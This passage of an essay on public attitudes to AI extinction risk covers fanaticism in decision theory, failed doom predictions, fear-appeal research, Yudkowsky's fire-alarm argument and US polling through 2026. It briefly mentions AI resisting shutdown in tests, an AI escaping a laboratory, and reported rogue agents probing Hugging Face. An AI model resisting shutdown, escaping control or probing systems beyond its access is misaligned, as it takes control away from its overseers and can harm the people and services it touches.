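Each trade looks excellent, yet someone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Accepting them all is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Stopping somewhere is timidity, because it means that no gain, however large, makes up for a very slightly lower chance of getting it. The only way to avoid both is to say that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first, which means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

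Few people want to give up transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original item and less money.

Fanaticism leads to its own paradox. A gamble might offer a 1/2 chance of saving 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of saving 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Someone who goes by expected value would prefer the gamble to any result it could have, and after any result would want to trade it for another try. Fanatics would also prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite good to any finite good, so they might spend their lives pursuing it.

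Wilkinson accepts fanaticism as the least bad choice, partly because people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as willing to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as when it had a 1-in-a-million chance. Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept one of two absurdities. Either multiplying every outcome in two gambles by the same factor can reverse which gamble is better, or a tiny difference in probability can matter more than an astronomical difference in value.

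Later writers have been less sure. Jeffrey Sanford Russell examined the principle that events far away in space and time should not affect which option is best. The general principle counts against fanaticism, while restricted versions support fanaticism, and Russell concludes that every consistent view has some strange implication. Barrett argues that fanatics face nearly the same problems as their opponents, so these problems are no reason to become a fanatic. Tarsney thinks a rational person may lean toward or away from fanaticism but may not go to either extreme.

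Tarsney also has an argument that would make most theories agree with expected value in practice. We are very unsure how much good and harm exists beyond our influence, including in the lives of all past people and animals. If that uncertainty amounts to ten billion lives, saving one life for certain raises the chance that the world's total value passes any given level by only about one in ten billion. A vast benefit with a probability well above that can raise the chance by more at every level, so even a cautious person should prefer it. But the argument assumes that we should add up everyone's welfare, including that of the dead. Many people would deny that their ignorance about the dead should affect whom they help now.

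### The risk and one person's influence on it

Most people don't have to settle this dispute to decide whether AI is dangerous. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is 500 times Buffon's limit, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times it. The 0.09% estimate from Elena's neighbour is also above the limit. Whether all these estimates are far too high is a question about the evidence, and a rule about ignoring small probabilities doesn't help with it.

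One person's influence on the outcome is a separate question. Suppose Elena is thinking of writing to her representative to support an AI safety law.

chance that her letter prevents a catastrophe = (chance of a catastrophe without the law) × (chance that the law would prevent it) × (chance that her letter decides whether the law passes)

If these are 5%, 10% and one in 10 million, their product is one in 2 billion, which works out to four lives in expectation. The figures are invented, but only the last is tiny, and it would be about as small if she wrote about hospitals or schools.

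The EA Forum's *Pascal’s mugging*, an entry on a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, compares such causes to voting. Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that an average American voter had a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate would have been worth $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans, a vote had an expected value of $5,000 to the country. People generally don't consider it fanatical to spend half an hour voting, despite the tiny chance of deciding the result.

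The comparison between voting and writing a letter about AI is limited, because every vote helps its candidate and enough votes will certainly win, while a letter may support a law that turns out to be useless or harmful. The size of the sacrifice also matters. Someone can consistently vote and write the letter but decline to give up a career for a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction.

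Some people have far more influence. The head of a leading AI company can delay a dangerous system, and a government can pay for research that no individual could afford. Suppose a $10 billion programme would lower the risk of human extinction from 5% to 4.9%. Among the 340 million people now living in the United States alone, it would save 340,000 lives in expectation, at about $29,000 each. American regulators often approve safety rules that cost millions of dollars per life saved. This case for the programme doesn't rely on future generations or minute probabilities, but it depends on whether the money would really lower the risk by that much.

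| Argument for concern | Probability it relies on | Is that probability tiny? |
|---|---|---|
| AI could kill me and everyone I know, so I should find out more | The chance of a catastrophe | Not on most experts' estimates |
| The government should pay for safety research | The reduction in risk from the whole programme | Probably not, if the research works |
| I should write a letter or make a donation | The chance that my contribution decides the outcome | Yes, as with voting |
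| So many people could live in the future that any chance of saving them outweighs everything else | Any chance above zero | It can be, as in the mugging |

Only the last argument needs fanaticism. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, shows how easily someone could abuse it. In the paper, a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, arguing from plausible claims about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act will affect it. Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, has said that people worried about existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large effects.

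### Failed predictions of doom

Doubters also dismiss the danger because people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. It is fair to conclude from such cases that people predict disaster too readily, and that a prediction without evidence deserves little attention.

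With extinction, however, we can't judge forecasters from a record of false warnings, because nobody can look back on a correct forecast of their own species' extinction. If forecasters on 100 planets warn of extinction and half of them are right, 50 planets die. Historians on the other 50 find that every past warning of extinction was false. Historians on a planet whose forecasters knew nothing would find the same.

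Survival may still be a reassuring sign. Suppose there are also 100 planets that were never in danger, where the warnings were all false. Of the 150 planets with living historians, 100 were never in danger, so a historian who doesn't know which kind they live on might put the odds at two to one that theirs was safe. Some philosophers accept this reasoning. Others reply that any living historian was bound to find that their planet had survived, and so learns nothing from its survival.

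How much a failed warning should count also depends on how confident the person giving it was. If people accurately put the chance of disaster at 5% in twenty independent cases, there was a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that no disaster would happen in any of them. If they accurately put it at 90% in five cases, that chance was only one in 100,000, so people who gave five such warnings and were wrong every time deserve to lose their credibility. Miller's followers, who named the day, deserve to lose theirs too. A researcher who puts the risk from AI at 5% would not deserve to, even if the century ended safely.

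Predictions of lesser events are a better test because people will be alive to check them whether or not they come true. Ehrlich's forecast of famine was one such prediction, and the fact that the famine he predicted did not happen counts fully against it. For AI, such predictions include when systems will reach a given ability and whether they will resist shutdown in tests. The record on abilities is mixed. Herbert Simon expected far too much in the 1960s, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too little.

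## Fear, avoidance and waiting for others to react

Someone who finds the argument about AI plausible may still put it out of mind, either because it is too frightening or because nobody else seems worried. Large replications have cast doubt on the best-known theory of how people react to reminders of death, and messages meant to frighten people usually persuade them a little. The classic experiment on people who stay calm because others do is old and small, but it found a very large effect.

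### Terror management theory

In 1986 the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory, which holds that the knowledge of death would terrify people if they had no defences against it. One defence is belief in a culture that will outlast them, and another is the self-esteem they get from living up to its standards. According to the theory, a reminder of death makes people cling to both, so an American who has just thought about dying should dislike criticism of America more than usual. Later versions add a more direct defence that comes first, in which people push the thought away or find fault with the evidence.

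Trippenbach and colleagues use the theory to explain why warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement. They argue that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention but then sets off these defences, so most people dismiss it. They suggest that people who work on AI safety acted on the same warnings because they are unusually able to cope with reminders of death. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages, extinction was the least effective theme, though people may have found it hard to believe rather than too distressing to think about.

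The theory has done badly in replications. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Americans who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff describe how 21 American laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 2,200 people. About half the laboratories worked without expert advice, and the rest used a procedure that drew on advice from several of the original researchers. Neither group found the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), whereas published studies had averaged about 0.8.

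Three defenders of the theory, including Pyszczynski, objected that the plan had called for at least 40 people in each condition, and they found a significant effect when they left out the smaller laboratories. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then tried 45 combinations of rules about which people and laboratories to include (*Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*), and most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect. The timing may have mattered, because the laboratories collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, when Americans' feelings about their country may have been unusual. But *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports another set of failed replications.

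Writing about death does bring it to mind slightly. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had about 3,400 students in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. Some then completed word fragments, six of which could become death-related words. For example, "COFF _ _" could become "coffin" or "coffee". The students who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain. They also produced more of these words immediately than after a delay, although many supporters of the theory believe that people suppress such thoughts at first.

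These experiments did not test whether people dismiss warnings. But many public health messages mention death, so research on those messages should show whether reminders of death make people reject a message.

### Fear appeals

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, and compared those who received a frightening message with those who received a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. An effect of that size puts about 61% of the people who receive the message above the median of those who don't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Beyond a moderate level, more fear made no difference, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found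 no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

In studies that measured the result on the same day, messages that used the word "death" were persuasive on average, but their effect was 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that did not use it. This difference might be a sign of mild defensiveness, though the messages also differed in other ways, and Tannenbaum and colleagues did not count it as significant.

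Most of this research concerns health, and fear seems to be much less effective on public issues. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons that measured what people did or intended to do. The overall effect was 0.31, but it varied greatly by subject:

| Subject of the message | Comparisons | Effect (standard deviations) |
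|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16 | 0.55 |
| Vaccines, other diseases and weight | 30 | 0.52 |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 33 | 0.32 |
| Smoking | 29 | 0.27 |
| Driving | 6 | 0.13 |
| Environment and society | 11 | 0.06 |

A warning about AI belongs in the last row, where the effect is close to zero. That row includes only eleven comparisons, and possibly none of them resembles a warning about extinction. Still, a warning about AI would probably be less effective than the average fear appeal.

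### Fear and the belief that action can help

A person can get vaccinated but can do little alone about pollution, which may be why fear appeals about society have so little effect. The communication researcher Kim Witte built this difference into the extended parallel process model in 1992. The model describes two judgments:

1. People first judge the threat. If it seems minor or unlikely to affect them, they ignore the message.
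2. If the threat frightens them, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think so, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce the fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

The model can explain why the same warning leads one person to work on AI safety and another to change the subject. It also fits the campaigners against nuclear war in the 1980s, who believed political action could prevent it.

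Experiments partly support it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 for messages that said the action would work or that people could do it, and 0.21 for messages that said neither. Bigsby and Albarracín separated the two kinds of reassurance. Messages that said the action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that left this out, while saying that people could do it seemed to make no difference. That comparison is mostly between different studies, though, since only one study in their collection varied the two independently.

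Other results count against the stronger forms of the model. Fear appeals without reassurance still had a positive effect, so fear without a remedy does not usually drive people into denial. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy had an effect of 0.23, no worse than messages with no information about whether it worked.

This suggests that people are more likely to respond to a warning about AI if it comes with a remedy they believe in. "Get a tetanus vaccination" is a good remedy because it is cheap and known to work. "Support international oversight of AI" is vaguer, and nobody can promise that it will work. Asking for a single action may also work better than asking for a lasting commitment, since fear appeals had twice the effect (0.43 against 0.21) when they recommended something people need to do only once. But someone who thinks that nothing they do would help may have considered the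 fifth judgment, whether the danger calls for action now, and answered no, rather than being in denial.

### Avoiding bad news

Some people avoid the fear by not finding out. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero asked adults in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know about future events such as a divorce or the date of their own death. Between 85% and 90% did not want to know about the bad ones.

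People avoid information even when it would be useful. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disease with no cure, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of developing it. A genetic test can predict it almost perfectly, but the economist Emily Oster and colleagues found that few people at risk take the test. Untested people tend to plan their retirement and other parts of their lives as if they were healthy.

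Avoidance can also be weak. The economist Rebecca Thornton offered people in rural Malawi randomly assigned payments for collecting their HIV test results. Only 34% of those offered nothing collected their results, and even the smallest payment doubled that share. Many people had apparently stayed away because of inconvenience or mild reluctance rather than terror.

Avoiding bad news can be reasonable. People who consider only their own interests should seek it out if

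(chance that the news changes what they do) × (benefit of the change) > distress of knowing

Someone at risk of Huntington's might reasonably decline the test because no treatment exists, although the result could help them decide whether to have children. Elena, the pharmacist, could likewise stop reading about AI before bed if the articles are all much the same and she has already decided what to do.

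This excuse has limits. A calculation of Elena's own interests leaves out the benefit to other people, who would gain most from anything useful she did about AI. The excuse is also much weaker for a legislator or the head of an AI company, whose decisions could change a great deal. And avoiding news about a danger is no reason to think the danger is small, though many untested people at risk of Huntington's seem to have behaved as if theirs was. Meikle and Bonner's participants, who rejected the unpleasant implications of growth rates they had predicted themselves, may have made a similar mistake.

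### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while smoke from a vent slowly filled the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups (38%). Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it.

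If the three students in each group had acted independently, each with a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). So the students must have influenced one another. Latané and Darley thought that each student tried to appear calm while looking to the others to see whether the smoke was dangerous, so they all saw calm faces and concluded that nothing was wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately share a feeling but each wrongly thinks the others don't.

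Only ten students were in the condition with actors, and they were strangers who had about six minutes to react. People in groups do not always stay passive. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa and found that at least one bystander stepped in during 91% of them. Somebody was more likely to help when more people were present. But a fight is easy to recognize, whereas the danger from AI is ambiguous, like the smoke from the vent, which some of the students later said they had thought was steam.

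Other people's calm can also be good evidence that a danger is small. AI researchers have had years to discuss the danger of AI, and one who seems unconcerned may have studied the arguments and rejected them. To find out whether pluralistic ignorance affects views of AI, pollsters could ask people how worried they are and how worried they think others are. If people consistently underestimated how worried others were, they would be in the same position as the students.

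### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, applies the experiment to AI. He notes that smoke under a door is a better sign of fire than an alarm is, and that he couldn't recall ever hearing an alarm that turned out to be for a real fire. Yet people who would hesitate over the smoke will leave when they hear the alarm. He attributes this to common knowledge, meaning that everyone hears the alarm, everyone knows that everyone else hears it, and so on, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that people who hesitate over smoke think they are unsure whether there is a fire, but are really worried about what others will think.

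AGI has no fire alarm, according to Yudkowsky, because people have not agreed on any sign that it is close. Even inventors can misjudge how near they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two flew in 1903. Anyone who plans to start working on safety once AGI is clearly near may therefore wait until it is too late. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, astronomers spot an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years, and people start thinking about it that day. Those who prefer to wait should at least have a timetable of what to do and when, and Yudkowsky suspects that people without one are just procrastinating.

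Later events support him on one point. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including playing chess and Go, creating art and driving cars. AI can now do all of these, but there is still no wide agreement that AGI is imminent. The page gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm, and AI reached that standard in July 2025.

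In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI is approaching, such as self-driving cars and AI doctors. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a response on the EA Forum, objected that there might be too little time between those signs and AGI. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but few people have treated them as a reason to act.

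### Gradual warnings and visible events

Grace (2021), who also leads the surveys of AI researchers, doubts that people need an alarm or that alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. People often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the person sitting among actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In a 1979 fire at a British Woolworths store, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals.

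Grace thinks people usually come to take a danger seriously as evidence accumulates and a few people accept the embarrassment of speaking up early, which makes it easier for others to follow. The fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. According to a summary of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms*, people took precautions over the ozone hole, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA, though there was no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about them.

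This is a good reply to the claim that people will wait forever, but it is less reassuring if time is short. Scientists have warned about climate change for decades, and emissions have mostly kept rising. Grace admits that the usual process doesn't look obviously adequate for dealing with AGI.

People could also try to build an alarm for AI risk. Grace notes that caution is less embarrassing when the evidence doesn't rely on one person's judgment, which is why a hypochondriac might find a blood oxygen monitor useful. Anonymous surveys of AI researchers can help because they let someone cite a median estimate of 5% rather than only their own fears. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them from childhood. If so, governments could decide in advance how to respond if an AI resisted shutdown in a test, and practise that response.

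Visible events such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have made it easier for experts to speak publicly about the risk of extinction from AI. Six months after the release, hundreds of them signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, although other advances in AI and the efforts of campaigners could also explain the timing. The public's response has been narrower. Trippenbach and colleagues report that hardly anyone searched the web for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to AI. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low.

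People seem to respond to the kind of harm they have seen. An AI caught trying to escape from a laboratory would be a more relevant warning, but nobody can count on a harmless failure coming before a catastrophic one. A small accident might even reassure people if engineers quickly fixed its immediate cause.

### What experts risk and gain by sounding alarmed

People who speak first about the dangers of AI take a risk. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about these dangers without considering the effect on the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not enforce such agreements. Researchers who keep their jobs may still fear that colleagues will group them with people who wrongly predicted doom.

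Sounding alarmed can bring people donations, book sales and invitations to speak. In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to get rules that would hold back their competitors. A company that calls its own product dangerous also tells investors that the product is powerful. But companies have reasons to reassure people too, because fear may drive customers away and lead governments to pass stricter laws.

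A warning is better evidence if the person giving it would have kept quiet had there been no danger. In odds, the rule is

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real) / (chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose Elena thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious danger. A campaign group might warn of it 95% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't, so its warning should raise her estimate only to about 6%. A researcher who risked a career by speaking might do so 20% of the time if the danger were real and 4% of the time if it weren't, so that warning should raise her estimate to about 21%. These invented figures show why warnings from inside the industry, like some of those in September 2026, can deserve extra weight.

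By the same figures, one researcher's silence should lower Elena's estimate only from 5% to 4.2%, since most researchers in that position would say nothing either way. The silence of ten would lower it to less than 1% if each had decided independently, but they may be keeping quiet because of one another, as the students in the smoke experiment did.

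## Why widespread worry about AI may not become a priority

Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI threatening humanity, but very few name AI among the issues that matter most to them. These answers are compatible because people can agree that a danger is worrying without comparing it to anything else, while ranking it means weighing it against other concerns, such as rent and health care. Some psychologists have suggested that people can only worry about so much at once, but tests of this idea have mostly found evidence against it.

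### American fear of AI since 2023

The polling company YouGov regularly asks Americans whether they are concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. According to MarketingProfs, 36% were very or somewhat concerned in late 2024. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June.

Over a longer period, concern has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026:

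| Group | Concerned in 2023 | Concerned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Even if each survey included only 300 liberals, chance would seldom move their figure by more than eight points, so the 19-point rise is almost certainly real. The rise was probably not steady. Both groups were above 40% in 2023, but the whole country was at 36% in late 2024, so concern seems to have dipped after the first excitement over ChatGPT.

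The split between the parties is recent. In August 2025, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats (18% to 12%) to pick AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction (YouGov, 2025). That October, Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 worries about AI and found that their politics had no significant effect on their overall concern. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

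People's views on AI may be following those of politicians. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and promoted AI as an economic priority. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI will act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. These opposite shifts fit that explanation, and AI's progress alone can't account for them because both parties saw the same technology.

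Who gives the warning may also matter. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Broader unease about AI has hardly changed in three years. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. Ignorance does not explain this well, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 78% of respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

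People who know or use AI more are, if anything, more worried about extinction. In the 2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, concern reached 49% among those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In another poll by YouGov, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Yet weekly users were also more optimistic about AI's effect on society. In June 2025, 51% of them expected it to be positive and 27% expected it to be negative. Perhaps people who use AI a lot expect it to have larger effects, both good and bad. Frequent users are also younger than average, so age may explain part of the difference.

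### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction became major news, and Paul Christiano and other prominent figures in the field backed it. The AI company heads Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The newspaper also reported that rogue OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, two months before a major hack.

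Several polls followed within weeks. On September 13–15, Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for *Politico*. Of these, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. But when asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing it on their own.

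It is unclear whether the warnings caused these results, because the pollsters had not asked the same questions about extinction just before September. YouGov's figures show that liberals became more worried between 2023 and September 2026, but this could have happened well before the warnings. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI is rare.

In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. When it repeated the question in September, the figure was 53%. A month of frightening headlines had apparently not changed that expectation. This is reasonable enough, since a warning about losing control of future systems is not evidence of whether a chatbot will give people bad advice.

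The *Politico* question includes the word "eventually", so a person who thinks that AI will destroy humanity in 500 years can honestly answer "almost certain" and see no reason to do anything this year. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about specific time frames in 2023, 9% thought that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought this was so within 50 years.

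Many people also have mixed feelings about those who issued the warnings. In the *Politico* poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought they were advertising their products. Quinnipiac University found that 74% had little or no trust in these leaders. Someone can distrust a chief executive and still believe the warning, just as people believed tobacco executives who admitted that smoking kills.

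### What people mean by "concerned"

The share of Americans who seem to fear AI depends greatly on how pollsters ask. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll in which 3,008 registered voters said both whether they thought extinction was likely and which issues mattered most to them. YouGov (2026) let people choose from a list of feelings about AI. The table compares these results with some from other polls.

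| Question | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University) | September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI eventually destroys humanity (The Express Tribune) | September 2026 | 63% |
| Likely that AI will cause human extinction (Jain) | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Scared about advances in AI (YouGov) | March–April 2026 | 23% |
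| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov) | August 2025 | 16% |
| AI is among the two most important issues (Jain) | May–June 2026 | 6% |

Most of the range must come from differences in the questions, because a shift in public opinion from 6% to 73% in four months would have been obvious. Some of the variation may still reflect real changes of opinion, since the dates and samples differ.

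Part of the explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey suggests. The YouGov poll that compared users of AI with people who never used it also covered nine possible causes of human extinction. In that poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, behind nuclear weapons (70%), world war (67%) and an act of God (62%), and 25% thought the same of an alien invasion. When YouGov later asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes, only 2% picked aliens.

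A rough correction is possible if some share of people, q, say "likely" to everything and the rest answer sincerely:

observed share = q + (1 − q) × sincere share

If everyone who called an alien invasion likely was merely being agreeable, q is 0.25 and the sincere share for AI is (0.44 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 25%. This probably overcorrects, because some people really do fear aliens, but it still suggests that agreeable respondents could account for a good part of the 44%.

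Pollsters can also prompt an answer by describing the danger. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. Of 2,000 adults, 63% said yes and 17% said no. Demand Progress is an advocacy group, and its question would be hard to answer with a no, because it asks only whether something *could* happen and gives alarming examples. The result doesn't show how many respondents had connected AI with nuclear weapons before reading the question.

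Even a sincere "somewhat concerned" can be a mild feeling. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in everyday life about AI's negative effects, and estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all. Another 21% reported a fair amount of worry, and fewer than 10% reported more. People had seen much less of AI then, so worry may well be higher now. But saying you are concerned is still different from worrying in everyday life, and some respondents may worry about AI on a given day only because a pollster asked about it.

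### Where AI ranks among public issues

Political scientists use "salience" to mean how high an issue ranks when people name or order the problems that matter most to them. A politician can safely ignore a worry that most voters share if it won't affect how any of them vote.

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, 6% put AI among their two top issues, and 25% did the former without doing the latter. These figures are enough to fill in the rest:

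| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who thought extinction from AI was likely ranked AI highly as a political priority (2/27), compared with about 5% of other voters (4/73). Both figures are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made people barely more likely to prioritize AI. About two-thirds of those who ranked AI highly did not think extinction was likely, so they must have had another concern, such as jobs.

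Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". They could name only two issues, so someone who ranked AI third would look the same as someone who had never thought about it. Suppose Elena, the pharmacist, is somewhat concerned about human survival, has a mother who needs expensive care, and dislikes the government. She might name health care and democracy but still care a good deal about AI.

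PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that in the November 2026 midterm elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Only the remaining three in ten chose any other issue, such as immigration, health care or AI.

AI did matter to voters as a local issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called AI data centers a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed building one in their community. Most Republicans were also opposed, although they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Data centers were not the most important issue, and people could call any number of issues a "major factor", so this is a weaker test of voters' priorities than a ranking.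 Even so, the prospect of a data center nearby seems to have influenced voters in a way that the risk of extinction had not.

The public gives AI low priority outside the United States too. In 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They expected AI to make many things they cared about worse, but ranked it well down their list of concerns. Climate change is a similar case. In a 2021 survey of young people in ten countries, over half agreed that "humanity is doomed", but green parties have not won over a comparable share of young voters.

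### Reasons for ranking AI low

Many people expect AI to change society more than their own lives. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, while 19% thought it would affect their own life a lot. Jain and colleagues argue that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting them. One result from their poll fits this idea. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already used most.

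Opinion could then change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls gave little hint of how much that issue would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights. In the same conversation, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI. The comparison with abortion is uncomfortable because voters could still punish a party after losing a right, which would be impossible after an extinction.

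Doubts about what AI will be able to do may also keep it low on people's list of priorities, though these doubts are mainly part of their beliefs about timelines. In the YouGov poll, 44% expected AI to be worse than professionals at running a business ten years from now, and only 14% expected it to be better. Voters who expect it to still be worse in 2036 have little reason to expect it to seize control of the world before then.

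Voters also need a way to act on a concern. The Washington Times (2026) describes an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which AI was less popular than every other item except Iran. In the same poll, 33% thought both parties were inadequate on AI policy, and another 24% saw little difference between them. People who hold either view can't express even a strong fear of AI by choosing one party over the other. This may change if the partisan split continues to grow.

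Rethink Priorities has the most direct evidence of why people reject AI as a priority. In 2023 it showed Americans the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. It then repeated the survey and asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Of those who disagreed, just over a third said other problems were more important. Just under a quarter rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them still worried about other harms from AI.

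These are ordinary reasons, and they give little support to Yudkowsky's suggestion that the subject of extinction puts people into a "different mode of thinking". People who preferred other priorities had rejected the fifth judgment, that the danger calls for action now, and those who thought extinction would not happen had rejected the third. However, the reasons people write in a comment box may not be the ones that moved them. The statement's wording may also have influenced their answers, since it ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war but left out climate change, which many people consider the most urgent risk.

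### Support for slowing AI

Americans who do not rank AI as a high priority still tend to favour slowing it down. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control. In the *Politico* poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue.

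Support for stopping AI altogether depends on whether a poll offers a milder option. When Quinnipiac University offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Many who chose a pause in the *Politico* poll might have settled for a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

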